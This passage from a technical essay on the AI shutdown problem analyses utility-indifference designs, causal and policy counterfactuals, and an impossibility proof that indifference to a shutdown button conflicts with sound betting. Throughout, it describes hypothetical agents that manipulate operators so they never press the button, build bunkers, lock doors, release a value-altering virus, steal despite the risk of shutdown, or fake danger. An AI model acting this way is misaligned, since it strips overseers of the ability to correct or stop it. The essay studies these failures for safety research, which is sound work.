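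Carey and Everitt call Taylor's approach causal indifference and find two advantages over compensation. An intervention is well defined even if a press is impossible or certain, so the formula never divides by zero. The agent also gives weight to U_S before anyone presses the button, so it has a reason to stay able to shut down. They need to assume that every best first step leaves a compensated agent able to obey, whereas for a causally indifferent agent they need only assume that some obedient plan exists and that failing to shut down carries a large penalty. They still have to assume that the agent's best plans are cautious and leave the human vigilant.

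### Why the lottery device stops working

The agent in the lottery example buys a $1 ticket and builds a device to press the button unless the ticket wins. If the agent conditions on no press, it considers only futures in which the ticket wins. Under do(not pressed), the device pushes against a button that won't move, and under do(pressed), the button goes down whether or not the ticket wins. In both cases, the ticket still has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. If U_N and U_S value money equally, buying the ticket therefore lowers the score by 90 cents at any w, with or without the device.

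The asteroid's chance of hitting Earth also stays at 99 per cent in both terms. Leaving the button alone, pressing it only after a strike and pressing it only after a miss all score −0.99, so the agent no longer switches endlessly between plans.

The intervention makes the difference here, not the choice of w. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post, describes an agent that takes its weight on a press from a preset distribution over its own actions but still conditions on what the button does within each branch. A commenter pointed out three years later that the lottery trick works on this agent. It can't change the weight of the unpressed branch, but it can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever its ticket loses, which leaves only winning tickets in that branch.

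### Bets on the button and the wish to press it

Taylor calls the first problem with the die "bad bets". In the rare cases that the agent cares about, the button's position is unrelated to what the operators want, so the agent bets as if the two were always unrelated.

Suppose the operators want a press with probability 0.3. If we ignore the die, the button goes down 99 per cent of the time when they want a press and never when they don't. Someone offers the agent a contract that applies only if the operators want a press. It pays the agent 1 if the button stays up and costs it 0.9 if the button goes down. Let w be 1/2, and let U_N and U_S value the stake equally.

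- The agent's score changes by 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = +0.015.
- The true expected value is 0.3 × (0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = −0.264.

The agent accepts. It knows that the button works, but this knowledge is about the ordinary case, in which the agent's utility is always zero.

To profit from an agent that has a fixed w and conditions on the press, a bettor needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the press is. With this contract, the bettor only needs to know that the button is reliable, because the agent will accept and lose on average whether the operators want a press three times in ten or once in a thousand.

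### Setting w to the true probability

The true probability of a press in this example is 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297. The designers could set w to that figure, as the stable-action rule is meant to do. The agent would then price bets on the button alone correctly, as it already does with bets on the operators' wish. But it would still misprice bets on combinations of the two.

| Case | True probability | Agent's weight, w = 0.5 | Agent's weight, w = 0.297 |
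|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, pressed | 0.297 | 0.150 | 0.089 |
| Wanted, not pressed | 0.003 | 0.150 | 0.211 |
| Not wanted, pressed | 0 | 0.350 | 0.208 |
| Not wanted, not pressed | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.492 |

The contract now raises the agent's score by 0.211 × 1 − 0.089 × 0.9, or about 0.131, so correcting w has made the contract more attractive to the agent. The agent would also pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the button goes down when nobody wants it to, which almost never happens.

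Every weight in the last column is wrong by the same amount, 0.208. This is the covariance of the wish and the press:

P(wanted and pressed) − P(wanted) × P(pressed) = 0.297 − 0.3 × 0.297 = 0.208.

It would be zero only if the button's position were unrelated to the operators' wishes, which would make the button useless. For a given chance that the operators want the button pressed, a more reliable button makes the agent's errors larger.

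Insurance shows both what Taylor's design improves and what it still gets wrong. A compensated agent would pay only about $110 for the earlier policy, which pays $10,000 after an accident. Taylor's agent will pay the full $1,000 that the policy is worth, because the intervention leaves the accident rate at one run in ten. But suppose the policy pays only if there is an accident and the programmers then press the button, which they do after nine in ten accidents. This policy is worth $900, but with w at the true 0.09, the agent will pay just $90, because it treats the accident and the shutdown as independent.

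Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might give the actual world a very low probability, because it ignores the correlation between the button and everything else. To check this with the table, suppose the button only pauses the agent for a day, and the operators decide afresh each morning whether to pause it. The button's state matches the operators' wishes on 99.7 per cent of days, but the agent gives a match a weight of only 0.089 + 0.492 = 0.581. The true probability of a match on all of the next 30 days is about 91 per cent, while the agent gives it a weight of about one in 12 million.

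Like the stable-action rule, this design ignores warnings. If the agent hears the operators decide to press the button, the true chance of a press rises to 0.99, but w stays at 0.297.

Raising w when such evidence arrives causes a different problem. In a discussion under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, someone worried that an agent whose weights follow the evidence wouldn't be reflectively stable, meaning that it would want to change its own rule. The operators' wish is no evidence of a press under the agent's initial weights, so raising w to 0.99 on learning of the wish seems like a mistake. The agent would then pay 0.99 for a ticket that it now values at 0.297. The chance of a wish is 0.3, so the agent expects to lose 0.3 × (0.99 − 0.297) = 0.208 on the ticket, and it would pay up to that amount to keep w fixed.

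The agent that conditions on a press and resets its weight after every observation has the opposite problem. A bookmaker could profit from that agent because it didn't raise its price for a press after a warning. Taylor's agent is consistent over time only if it never raises its price, so a bookmaker can't profit from it, but it keeps making bad bets.

### Operators who turn to force

Taylor credits the second problem to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It resembles the problem with Fallenstein's signal when programmers cut the electricity after a failed press, except that Taylor's operators use bombs. They almost never need bombs when the button works, but in a good share of the futures where the mechanism keeps the button from going down, they try to press it, fail, and turn to bombs.

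Suppose again that U_N is 10 if the operators leave the agent alone and 4 if they retaliate, as they always do when the button fails. With a 0.3 chance that the operators want to press the button, the unpressed branch is worth 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 8.2. At w = 1/2, the threat of retaliation lowers the agent's score by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so the agent would give up as much as 0.9 units to remove it. But the actual probability that the operators want a press and the button fails is only 0.003, which makes the true expected loss 0.003 × 6 = 0.018. This is another bad bet, because the agent would give up as much as fifty times what the protection is worth.

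The ways the agent might protect itself are more worrying than the resources it would use. It could build a bunker, but it could also manipulate the operators so that they don't use force, or so that they never want to press the button. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this brittle and unrealistic. It would also take away their backup just when they needed it.

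Carey and Everitt show that the agent can manipulate people even when there are no bombs. In their example, the operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and a manipulated operator may fail to ask for one. Manipulation also adds a little to the agent's normal reward. Both a compensated agent and a causally indifferent one manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request follows. In the worst case, the operator wants a shutdown, doesn't ask for it and gets a utility of −4. The operator's average utility is −1/4, whereas a shutdown would have given 0. The agent manipulates the operator for the small bonus, not to prevent a request, and gives no weight to making a request less likely.

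Taylor traced both problems to the agent's disregard for the ordinary case, which has almost all of the probability. Taylor thought a better design would probably have to avoid this kind of counterfactual altogether, but it was unclear whether such a design exists.

### Intervening on the wish instead

A later forum post, *Stop button*, makes the cut one step earlier, at the person's attempt to press the button. The agent gets utility for stopping if someone tries to press it, and for doing its normal task if nobody tries. The agent evaluates each case by intervening on the attempt and leaving the link between the attempt and the button intact.

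This removes the agent's incentive to bet that people will want to shut it down but the button won't be pressed. Under do(wanted), the agent correctly expects the button to go down 99 per cent of the time. The contract above would therefore change its score by 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.891) = −0.44, so it refuses. Bombs are also less of a concern, because nobody has tried to stop the agent in the futures where it pursues its normal task.

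But the operators' wish to press the button also has causes, such as accidents. Suppose accidents happen with probability 0.3, and the operators want a press after 99 per cent of them. A new contract pays 1 if there is an accident and nobody wants a press, and costs 0.9 if there is an accident and somebody does. If both parts of the utility function value the stake equally, the agent again scores the contract at +0.015, while its true expected value is again −0.264. Wherever the designers cut the chain of causes, the agent misprices bets that depend on events on both sides of the cut.

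The post admits that the agent has no reason to connect the machines it builds to the button, and that it may set up elaborate surveillance to find out whether anyone wants to press the button. A commenter raised a deeper objection. Suppose the agent starts work on a weapon, and the horrified operators want to stop it. Their wish has ordinary causes, but the agent's utility function is about wishes that an intervention has caused, so the commenter saw nothing to stop the agent from locking the doors.

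The author replied that training would impose the wish on people in the middle of all kinds of plans, including that one, so the agent would learn not to lock the doors. This relies on the agent being unable to tell an imposed wish from a natural one, just as Taylor's design relies on the agent not seeing the die. The commenter answered that an agent could tell them apart by frightening people and watching how they react. The author thought that training would give the agent no reason to try this, since people's attempts in training never depend on what it does. The commenter's doubt seems reasonable for a capable agent, which could use everything else it knows about people to work out how they react to threats.

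### Events the agent cannot influence

Both of these designs let the agent's goal depend on something that happens while it is running, and then make it ignore its own influence on that event. Another approach is to choose an event the agent can't influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximize whatever goal someone wrote down in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If they name the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If they name the goal that would have been there in an hour had they never switched the agent on, it again can't change its goal. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

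A goal can be open to manipulation even if the agent can't change any probabilities. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one. An outcome pump is similar, since it can change which futures include a button press without changing the probability of a press.

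Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. They call a process "uninfluenceable" if the agent's goal depends only on facts about its environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

The policy counterfactual of Armstrong and O'Rourke turns any event into one of this kind. The designers choose a default policy, a fixed rule for acting that the agent doesn't have to follow. For a shutdown button, the calculation has three steps:

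1. For each possible starting state of the world, find the probability that the operators would press the button if the agent followed the default policy.
2. Use everything the agent has actually observed to work out how likely each starting state is.
3. Average the probabilities from the first step, using the likelihoods from the second. Call the result y.

The agent then maximizes y × U_S + (1 − y) × U_N. Its actions may reveal the starting state but can't alter it. The agent may therefore expect to learn more about y, but no plan can raise or lower y on average. It gains nothing by building a device that connects the button to a lottery ticket, because the default policy doesn't include the device.

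A lot depends on the default policy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which addresses the related problem of protecting a delicate part of the world from an agent's influence, recommends a default that the designers trust. If they know how the delicate part tends to change when left alone, they can use a forecast instead. As a last resort, they can treat that part as fixed in its initial state.

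### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke test the idea on their concert robot, which gives everyone an "18 and over" wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Staff still check one guest in a hundred and fine the robot for mistakes. Half of the guests are old enough, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times in three. In the full version, the robot can also check a guest's ID at the door, but it loses 1 point for doing so. It also loses 1 point at the bar for serving someone without a wristband. The robot averages 149/300 of a point per guest (about 0.50) if it goes by looks, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

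The designers choose "always check ID" as the default policy. Following it would score badly, averaging −1 point per guest, but the robot only has to consider what would happen under it. Adults would get wristbands and minors wouldn't, so "this guest would have had a wristband" is true exactly when the guest is old enough. The robot now gains 1 point for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not the guest is wearing a wristband.

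The table gives the robot's expected points for each choice at the door, provided that it then makes the best choice at the bar.

| Choice at the door | Looks too young: original reward | Looks too young: counterfactual reward | Looks old enough: original reward | Looks old enough: counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | +0.987 | −0.007 | +0.993 | +0.333 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.327 |
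| Check ID | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

With the original reward, a wristband is worth almost a full point to the robot because it makes a sale possible. The counterfactual reward removes the wristband's effect on what a sale is worth, so the small remaining differences between giving and withholding one come from the fines, which favor honest judgement. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and later serves only those it believes to be adults.

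Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar comparison with learning agents on a small grid. An agent can collect money, worth 10 points if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if its proper career is medicine. Each step costs 0.1 points. The agent can learn which career is right by visiting one of its parents, and the default policy is to visit the mother. In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. An ordinary agent avoids both, so its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers, and it takes the money. It scores 4.9 points by that mixed goal but −0.1 by the correct goal, medicine. The agent with the counterfactual goal fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

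In another test, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The mother's answer counts as right because the default policy is to ask her. The ordinary agent asks the father, who is nearer, and scores 2.45 by that standard, while the counterfactual agent scores 5.0. The experiment can't show that the default was a good one, because an agent that asked the father was bound to do worse under this scoring whenever the parents disagreed.

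### When the agent bets at true odds

An agent with a policy counterfactual keeps the true probabilities of everything that actually happens. Suppose a contract adds x to both U_N and U_S in some future, where x may be negative. The agent's utility in that future then changes by

y × x + (1 − y) × x = x.

The agent averages x over all futures at their true probabilities, so it values the contract at its true expected value. This holds whether the contract depends on the button, the operators' wish, an accident, a failed signal or any combination. The agent scores the contract on a wish without a press at −0.264 and declines. Taylor's agent goes wrong because its two weights apply only in the rare futures where the mechanism acts, whereas the weights here add up to one in every future.

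The calculation fails if U_S doesn't count the stake. Suppose U_S cares only about whether the agent has shut down, so money matters to the agent only to the extent that the operators would not have pressed the button under the default policy. Let the chance of an actual press be 0.1, let the chance of a press under the default also be 0.1, and let both be true with probability 0.09. A contract pays 1 if nobody actually presses the button and costs l if somebody does. The agent's score then changes by

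0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × l.

The agent will risk up to 89 units to win 1, although the true odds justify risking only 9. Taking the bet at l = 80 raises its score by 0.09, but the bet's true expected value is −7.1. If U_S counted money half as much as U_N does, the agent would still risk up to about 16 units.

The size of the error depends on how closely actual presses match presses under the default policy. If they were independent, the agent would risk at most 0.81/0.09 = 9 units, which is correct. If they always coincided, it would accept any odds. So when U_S leaves out the stake, the most dangerous default policy is one that resembles what the agent actually does.

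The designers can correct this fault directly by writing a U_S that assigns money the same value as U_N does, but this doesn't work for a compensated agent.

### A press that no longer commands

The drawback of this design is that the button no longer controls the agent. The agent's goal depends on whether the operators would have pressed the button under the default policy, so actually pressing it doesn't change the goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this and recommend a causal counterfactual when people need to control the agent in the real world.

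The wristband robot already behaves this way. If a manager takes the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink, the original robot will stop serving that guest, but the robot with the counterfactual reward will keep serving them because, as an adult, they would have received a wristband after an ID check.

With a shutdown button, the loss is much more serious. If the default policy is to do nothing, the operators would hardly ever have a reason to shut down the idle machine, so y stays close to zero and the agent pursues U_N almost regardless of what they do. A default of acting at random has a similar weakness. A commenter on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* pointed out that if random actions would never lead people to press the button, the agent will ignore it. And if pressing the button physically cuts the agent's power, an agent pursuing U_N has the usual reason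 to stop people from reaching it.

An actual press can still be evidence about the starting state. Suppose y is 0.2 at first, and the operators press the button with probability 0.9 if they would have pressed it under the default, and 0.3 if they wouldn't have. After a press, y rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. If shutting down is worth 10 under U_S and 0 under U_N, and carrying on is worth 0 under U_S and 10 under U_N, the agent scores shutting down at 4.3 and carrying on at 5.7, so it keeps working despite the press.

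Another suggestion in that discussion was to choose a default that predicts the agent's real behavior reasonably well, so that more of the actual presses would match presses under the default. But if people press the button because the agent did something the default policy would not have done, that press has no match. If the designers let such a press count, the agent can again affect its own goal by choosing whether to provoke one. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. The designers would therefore have to settle in advance nearly everything they might want to correct later, even though a shutdown button is meant for mistakes they didn't foresee.

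## A proof that indifference and sensible betting conflict

Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual, the agent prices bets correctly, but the button no longer controls it. The other designs keep the button working, but their agents misprice some bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which Audere posted on LessWrong on 2 May 2023, shows that no formula can avoid this tradeoff. An agent that bets sensibly on an event and is also indifferent to it, even in a weak sense, must have circular preferences.

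### The two conditions

The proof applies to any event and to almost any utility function U that the designers want the agent to pursue. When the event is a press of the shutdown button, the conditions are:

- Sane pure bets: if a press is equally likely after actions A and B, and E[U; A] > E[U; B], the agent prefers A to B.
- Weak indifference: if E[U | pressed; A] > E[U | pressed; B] and E[U | not pressed; A] > E[U | not pressed; B], the agent prefers A to B.

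Audere connects both to the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for U. Sane pure bets is one way to state the requirement that the agent should otherwise maximize U_N. Weak indifference follows from the requirements that the agent have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. If A is better than B in both branches and the agent still chooses B, it loses utility whether or not the button is pressed, and can gain only a different chance of a press.

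Compensated agents and fixed-weight agents satisfy weak indifference, because an action that is better in both branches always scores higher. An ordinary expected utility maximizer satisfies sane pure bets. If no action can change the probability of a press, the ordinary maximizer satisfies both conditions, since E[U; A] then averages the two branches with the same weights for every action. The conflict arises only for an agent that can both bet on the press and influence it.

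### Northland and Southland

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. The agent can profit by betting on the result, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It has to send its bet by courier to someone in one of the two countries. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a "heretical" bet, meaning one against the country he is visiting. He also campaigns eloquently for peace, and will try to persuade that country's king to surrender. His visit leaves the country with only a 0.1 chance of winning.

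A winning bet pays 1, and the fee is 0.1. In the names of the four actions, the first letter stands for the courier's destination and the second for the country the agent bets on.

| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
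| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions together fix four preferences:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Northland in both cases, so the odds are the same, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. It prefers SS to NS, by weak indifference. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Southland in both cases, and again 0.8 is more than 0.1.
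4. It prefers NN to SN, by weak indifference. NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins.

These preferences form a circle. If the agent could pay 0.01 each time to change its instructions to the courier, it would pay four times and end up with its original instructions, 0.04 poorer, like the job candidate who kept paying the dean to swap contracts.

The conflict arises because a bet on Southland gains value as Southland becomes more likely to win, so an agent that values the bet correctly has a reason to help Southland. It can do so by giving up 0.1 to send the courier to Northland. Sports bodies ban players from betting on their own matches for much the same reason.

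Weak indifference can look like common sense because it resembles the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells the example that the statistician Jim Savage used to introduce that principle in 1954. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to his decision. He finds that he would buy if he knew one candidate would win, and also if he knew the other would, so he should buy. But his purchase doesn't affect the election, whereas the courier does affect the war. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explicitly requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. Without this condition, an action can be better in every state and worse overall, as SS is compared with NS. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once a population is divided into groups. The Stanford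 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) lists decision theory among the fields it affects.

### What a fixed weight earns

Suppose an agent gives Northland's victory a fixed weight v, whatever the courier does. Its scores are:

- NN: v
- NS: 0.9 − v
- SS: 1 − v
- SN: v − 0.1

NN always scores 0.1 higher than SN, and SS always scores 0.1 higher than NS, so the agent chooses NN if v is above one half, SS if v is below it, and either at exactly one half. Both choices are truly worth only 0.1, although an option worth 0.8 was available. If Northland's victory stands for an unpressed button, the compensated agent corresponds to v = 1 and chooses NN.

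The scores stay the same if we replace conditioning with intervention. The payoffs depend only on who wins and whether the agent paid the fee, so it doesn't matter whether we learn that Northland won or suppose that someone imposed the victory. An intervention disables the lottery device because the device correlates the button with the ticket. Here the winner is correlated only with the action, which is already fixed when the agent scores it.

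Olah and Taylor's stable-action rule doesn't help either. If the agent chooses NN, Northland's chance is 0.1, and SS scores higher at v = 0.1. If it chooses SS, the chance is 0.9, and NN scores higher. With interventions, the only stable policy is a fair coin toss between NN and SS, which is still worth 0.1.

A commenter on Audere's post suggested a better coin toss, between NS and SN, which is worth 0.8 and leaves Northland's overall chance of winning at one half. Conditioning and intervention give this toss different scores. If Northland wins, the coin has probably sent the courier to Southland with a bet on Northland, so the expected utility given a Northland victory is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 given a Southland victory. An agent that conditions, with v at one half, therefore scores the toss at 0.8 and chooses it over NN and SS, which score 0.5. Under an intervention,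 the winner is no evidence of how the coin fell, so the toss scores only 0.4 and the agent still picks NN or SS.

The coin solves this one problem for the conditioning agent but doesn't change its preferences among the original four actions. The designers still wouldn't be happy with the result, because whichever way the coin lands, the agent bets on a country and then pays to help that country win. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that keeping the overall probability of a button press unchanged is not enough, because an agent that causes presses its operators don't want, and prevents equally many that they do want, has still taken the decision away from them.

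### How widely the conflict applies

The conflict arises for a range of numbers. Let r be the chance that a country wins after the courier's visit, and c the fee. Betting on that country is truly worth r, and betting against it is worth 1 − r − c. The circle appears whenever c is above zero and below 1 − 2r. If r is 0.1, any fee below 0.8 produces it. If the courier is barely persuasive and r is 0.49, the fee has to be below 0.02, and an indifferent agent loses less than 0.02 by choosing badly. In this problem, an agent with less influence on the event loses less from the conflict.

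Audere extends the result to every nontrivial utility function, meaning any that gives at least two outcomes different utilities. The simplest case is an agent that cares only whether a single paperclip exists. The four letters can then offer it different chances of a paperclip.

| Action | Chance of a paperclip if Northland wins | Chance of a paperclip if Southland wins | True overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
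| NN | 1 | 1/11 | 2/11 |
| NS | 0 | 10/11 | 9/11 |
| SS | 1/11 | 1 | 2/11 |
| SN | 10/11 | 0 | 9/11 |

These figures are the original payoffs with 0.1 added and the sum divided by 1.1, so every comparison stays the same. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can face this problem if it can influence some event and someone offers it suitable lotteries.

An agent might never face the circle. A commenter proposed an agent that cares only about what happens while its switch is on, and noted that the circle doesn't appear for it. Audere replied that the theorem concerns what an agent would do across all situations. An agent with only one available action can't violate either condition, but the same agent will violate one of them in some other situation. If Northland's victory stands for the switch being on, the commenter's agent chooses NN and gets 0.1.

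Designers could try to keep their agent from influencing the button or betting on it. If they could reliably prevent the influence, they would have little need for indifference. To prevent the bets, they would have to screen every loan and construction plan that happens to work as one.

### Weakening indifference further

Designers might settle for plain indifference, a simpler condition than weak indifference. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two actions if they have the same expected utility given a press and the same expected utility given no press. Audere argues that this condition leads to the same conflict, because plain indifference and sane pure bets together imply weak indifference.

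1. Construct an action C with the same probability of a press as B, but the same expected utility as A in each branch.
2. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B.
3. By plain indifference, it is indifferent between A and C.
4. It therefore prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

A commenter asked how one would construct C. This is easy in the war problem. If A is SS and B is NS, C is a trip to Northland with a bet on Southland for which the courier waives his fee. In other problems such an action may not exist, for instance if A gets its results by an act that also changes the programmers' minds about the button.

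But the conflict can be proved without C. Suppose the courier waives the fee on every bet. NS then pays the same as SS whoever wins, and SN pays the same as NN, so a plainly indifferent agent is indifferent within each pair. By sane pure bets, it prefers NS to NN, since 0.9 is more than 0.1, and it prefers SN to SS for the same reason. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, since it prefers NS to NN, is indifferent between NN and SN, prefers SN to SS, and is indifferent between SS and NS.

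Both arguments assume that indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, but an agent that merely lacks a preference between two options needn't reason this way. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* draws a related conclusion from the agent's behavior. If an agent won't give anything up to make a button press more or less likely, but will make sacrifices for better outcomes both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, then its preferences must have gaps, meaning pairs of options between which it has no preference and isn't indifferent either. Agents designed to have no preferences between lifespans use such gaps. The post assumes transitivity (an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z) and calls abandoning it "much wilder territory".

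Some philosophers reject transitivity, as Thorstad notes, and others reject menu-independence, the assumption that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Rejecting either assumption doesn't help much here, because each of the four original actions is worse, according to one of the two conditions, than another action on the same menu. So the agent violates one of the conditions whatever it picks.

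### The war as a shutdown problem

The comparison of factories with interruptible work comes from a commenter who translated the war into shutdown terms. A Northland victory stands for no shutdown, and a Southland victory stands for a shutdown. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, so that evaluators will probably shut the agent down. Sending him to Southland stands for acting in a way that looks safe. A bet on Northland stands for building the factories, and a bet on Southland stands for doing the interruptible work.

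- NN: build the factories and look dangerous.
- NS: do interruptible work, and put extra effort into looking dangerous.
- SS: do interruptible work and look safe.
- SN: build the factories, and put extra effort into showing people that everything is safe.

The commenter admits that real payoffs wouldn't be so neat, but the translation still makes weak indifference look less attractive. Designers may want SN if the agent's demonstrations are honest, though none would want NS, in which the agent fakes danger in order to be shut down. Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer NN, because the demonstrations lower its payoff by 0.1 and their only benefit is a lower chance of shutdown. This requirement is the same whether the agent is reassuring people honestly or deceiving them.

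Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) accepts a similar drawback for agents that follow a close relative of weak indifference. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and stealing makes an early shutdown likely. Either way, it earns $1 at each later step until it shuts down. Stealing leaves the agent $1 richer than working would, whether the shutdown comes early or late, so it steals. An agent that maximized its total expected earnings would work, to keep running.

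Thornley argues that any agent that leaves its button alone will be reckless in this way. Suppose the agent is about to be shut down, and can either spend $1 of effort on disabling the button or ignore it and earn the full $2. The earnings and probabilities are the same as before, with disabling replacing working and ignoring replacing stealing. An agent whose preferences depend only on earnings therefore can't both refrain from stealing to avoid shutdown and leave the button alone. He suggests shutting down the thief and retraining it to count theft as a loss in itself, which would change its choice about stealing but not about the button.

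### Whether sane pure bets asks too much

The same commenter objected to sane pure bets by describing an AI that uses nanomedicine to raise human intelligence. Its U_N is higher when the gains come sooner. The AI can run careful studies and expand them with people's cooperation, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence and also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a button press is close to zero either way. The virus works faster, so under sane pure bets the AI should release it.

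This is a good reason to reject the condition as Audere states it. Two actions can make a press equally unlikely even though one does so by removing people's ability to want it. But the proof doesn't need such a broad condition. It applies sane pure bets only to NN against NS and to SS against SN. In each pair, the courier goes to the same country and has the same effect on the war, and only the bet in his bag and the fee for carrying it differ. A narrower condition, limited to actions that influence the event in the same way and differ only in a contract, would exclude the virus and still produce the circle.

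The commenter proposes scoring each action under an intervention on the press, with fixed weights on the two branches, much as Taylor's design does. The AI would then have no reason to make people love it, since their wishes couldn't affect an imposed press. It could still release a virus for the sake of speed, unless U_S heavily penalized this. In the war, it would get 0.1 with the fixed weights.

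### Whether a corrigible agent should be indifferent

Other readers questioned whether indifference is the right aim. One thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. Someone replied that if the agent also wants to keep running, it would have a reason to influence what its users want, either by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is.

Another reader pointed out that a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. Thorstad develops this idea, arguing that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could lead to disaster, so an agent that cares about avoiding disaster should often come to prefer shutdown once it hears the request. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent that responds this way doesn't need to be indifferent to the button,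 so the theorem is no obstacle to it.

This works if the agent cares about what people want and trusts their judgement. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to lack this concern has to argue that they will. That is a fair demand in a debate about how likely a catastrophe is, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where the agent's goals or beliefs have gone wrong. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that it is worth stopping even an agent that is right to resist, and losing whatever good it would have done, because the same button stops an agent that wrongly thinks it is right while it destroys the world.

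Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal instead of combining indifference with another goal. Such an agent would treat useful work as a way of serving the people in charge of it, so it would have no separate U_N to bet on. Harms later added that his attempt to formalize the idea had "failed catastrophically", so the idea cannot yet be tested against the war or any of the earlier bets.

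### Small violations

The theorem shows that an agent cannot satisfy both conditions perfectly. Audere concludes that designers should look for agents that violate one or both in clear, limited ways, with any losses "within well-defined bounds".

One way to limit a violation is to allow it in only one direction. Thorstad leaves out the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. For Audere's conditions, this suggests keeping only the half of weak indifference that stops the agent from giving something up to make a press less likely. In the war, this breaks the circle of preferences. The agent prefers NS to NN, NN to SN, and SN to SS, so it does interruptible work and provokes a shutdown.

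An agent that combines this half with sane pure bets in every situation has extreme preferences, though this half may sound tolerable by itself. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Work normally and bet against a press | 0.1 | 201 | −809 | 100 |
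| Provoke the programmers and make a slightly better bet | 0.2 | 201.5 | −808.5 | −0.5 |
| Provoke the programmers without betting | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer the second action to the first. The agent prefers the third to the second because the third is better by 0.5 in both branches and makes a press more likely. Sane pure bets also requires it to prefer the fourth to the third. If its preferences are transitive, it will give up 99 units to raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.2. With larger bets, the same steps work for any sacrifice and any increase in the chance of a press, however small. If the agent kept the other half of weak indifference instead, it would sacrifice anything to make a press less likely.

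Designers could instead limit the size of both violations. Suppose an agent's score is half its true expected utility and half the score of a fixed-weight agent with w = 0.25. If the true probability of a press is 0.9, it values a ticket that pays 1 after a press at 0.575, so its error is 0.325, compared with 0.65 for the fixed-weight agent. It will also give up half as much as an ordinary maximizer to change the chance of a press. Halving the pricing error halves the most it can lose on each ticket. Halving its motive to interfere doesn't guarantee that it will interfere less, because it will still block the button if doing so takes almost no resources.

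## Ways to live with the conflict: internal traders, accepted losses and missing preferences

No agent can be indifferent to the shutdown button and also price every bet on it correctly, but designers can partly choose which bets go wrong and how much the agent loses on them. They can split the agent into parts that bet against each other, accept the losses and try to limit them, or train an agent that has no preference about how long it runs.

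### Two subagents that bet on the button

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, proposed an agent made of two subagents, each with its own goal. The first maximizes U_N under do(not pressed), so it acts as if the button will stay up whatever happens. The second maximizes U_S under do(pressed), so it acts as if the button will go down whatever happens. Either subagent can veto a plan, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Neither has a reason to interfere with the button, because each plans as if nothing could change its position.

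The two subagents start by betting with each other. Suppose the agent manages $100. The first subagent can promise the second all of the money if the button goes down, and the second can promise the first all of it if the button stays up. Each gives up nothing by its own reckoning. Each then counts on having the whole $100, so their valuations of the account add up to $200. Wentworth calls this a free move for both sides and expects them to make it before any other deal. The bets also give the designers what they want, because U_N then governs the agent until the button is pressed and U_S governs it afterwards.

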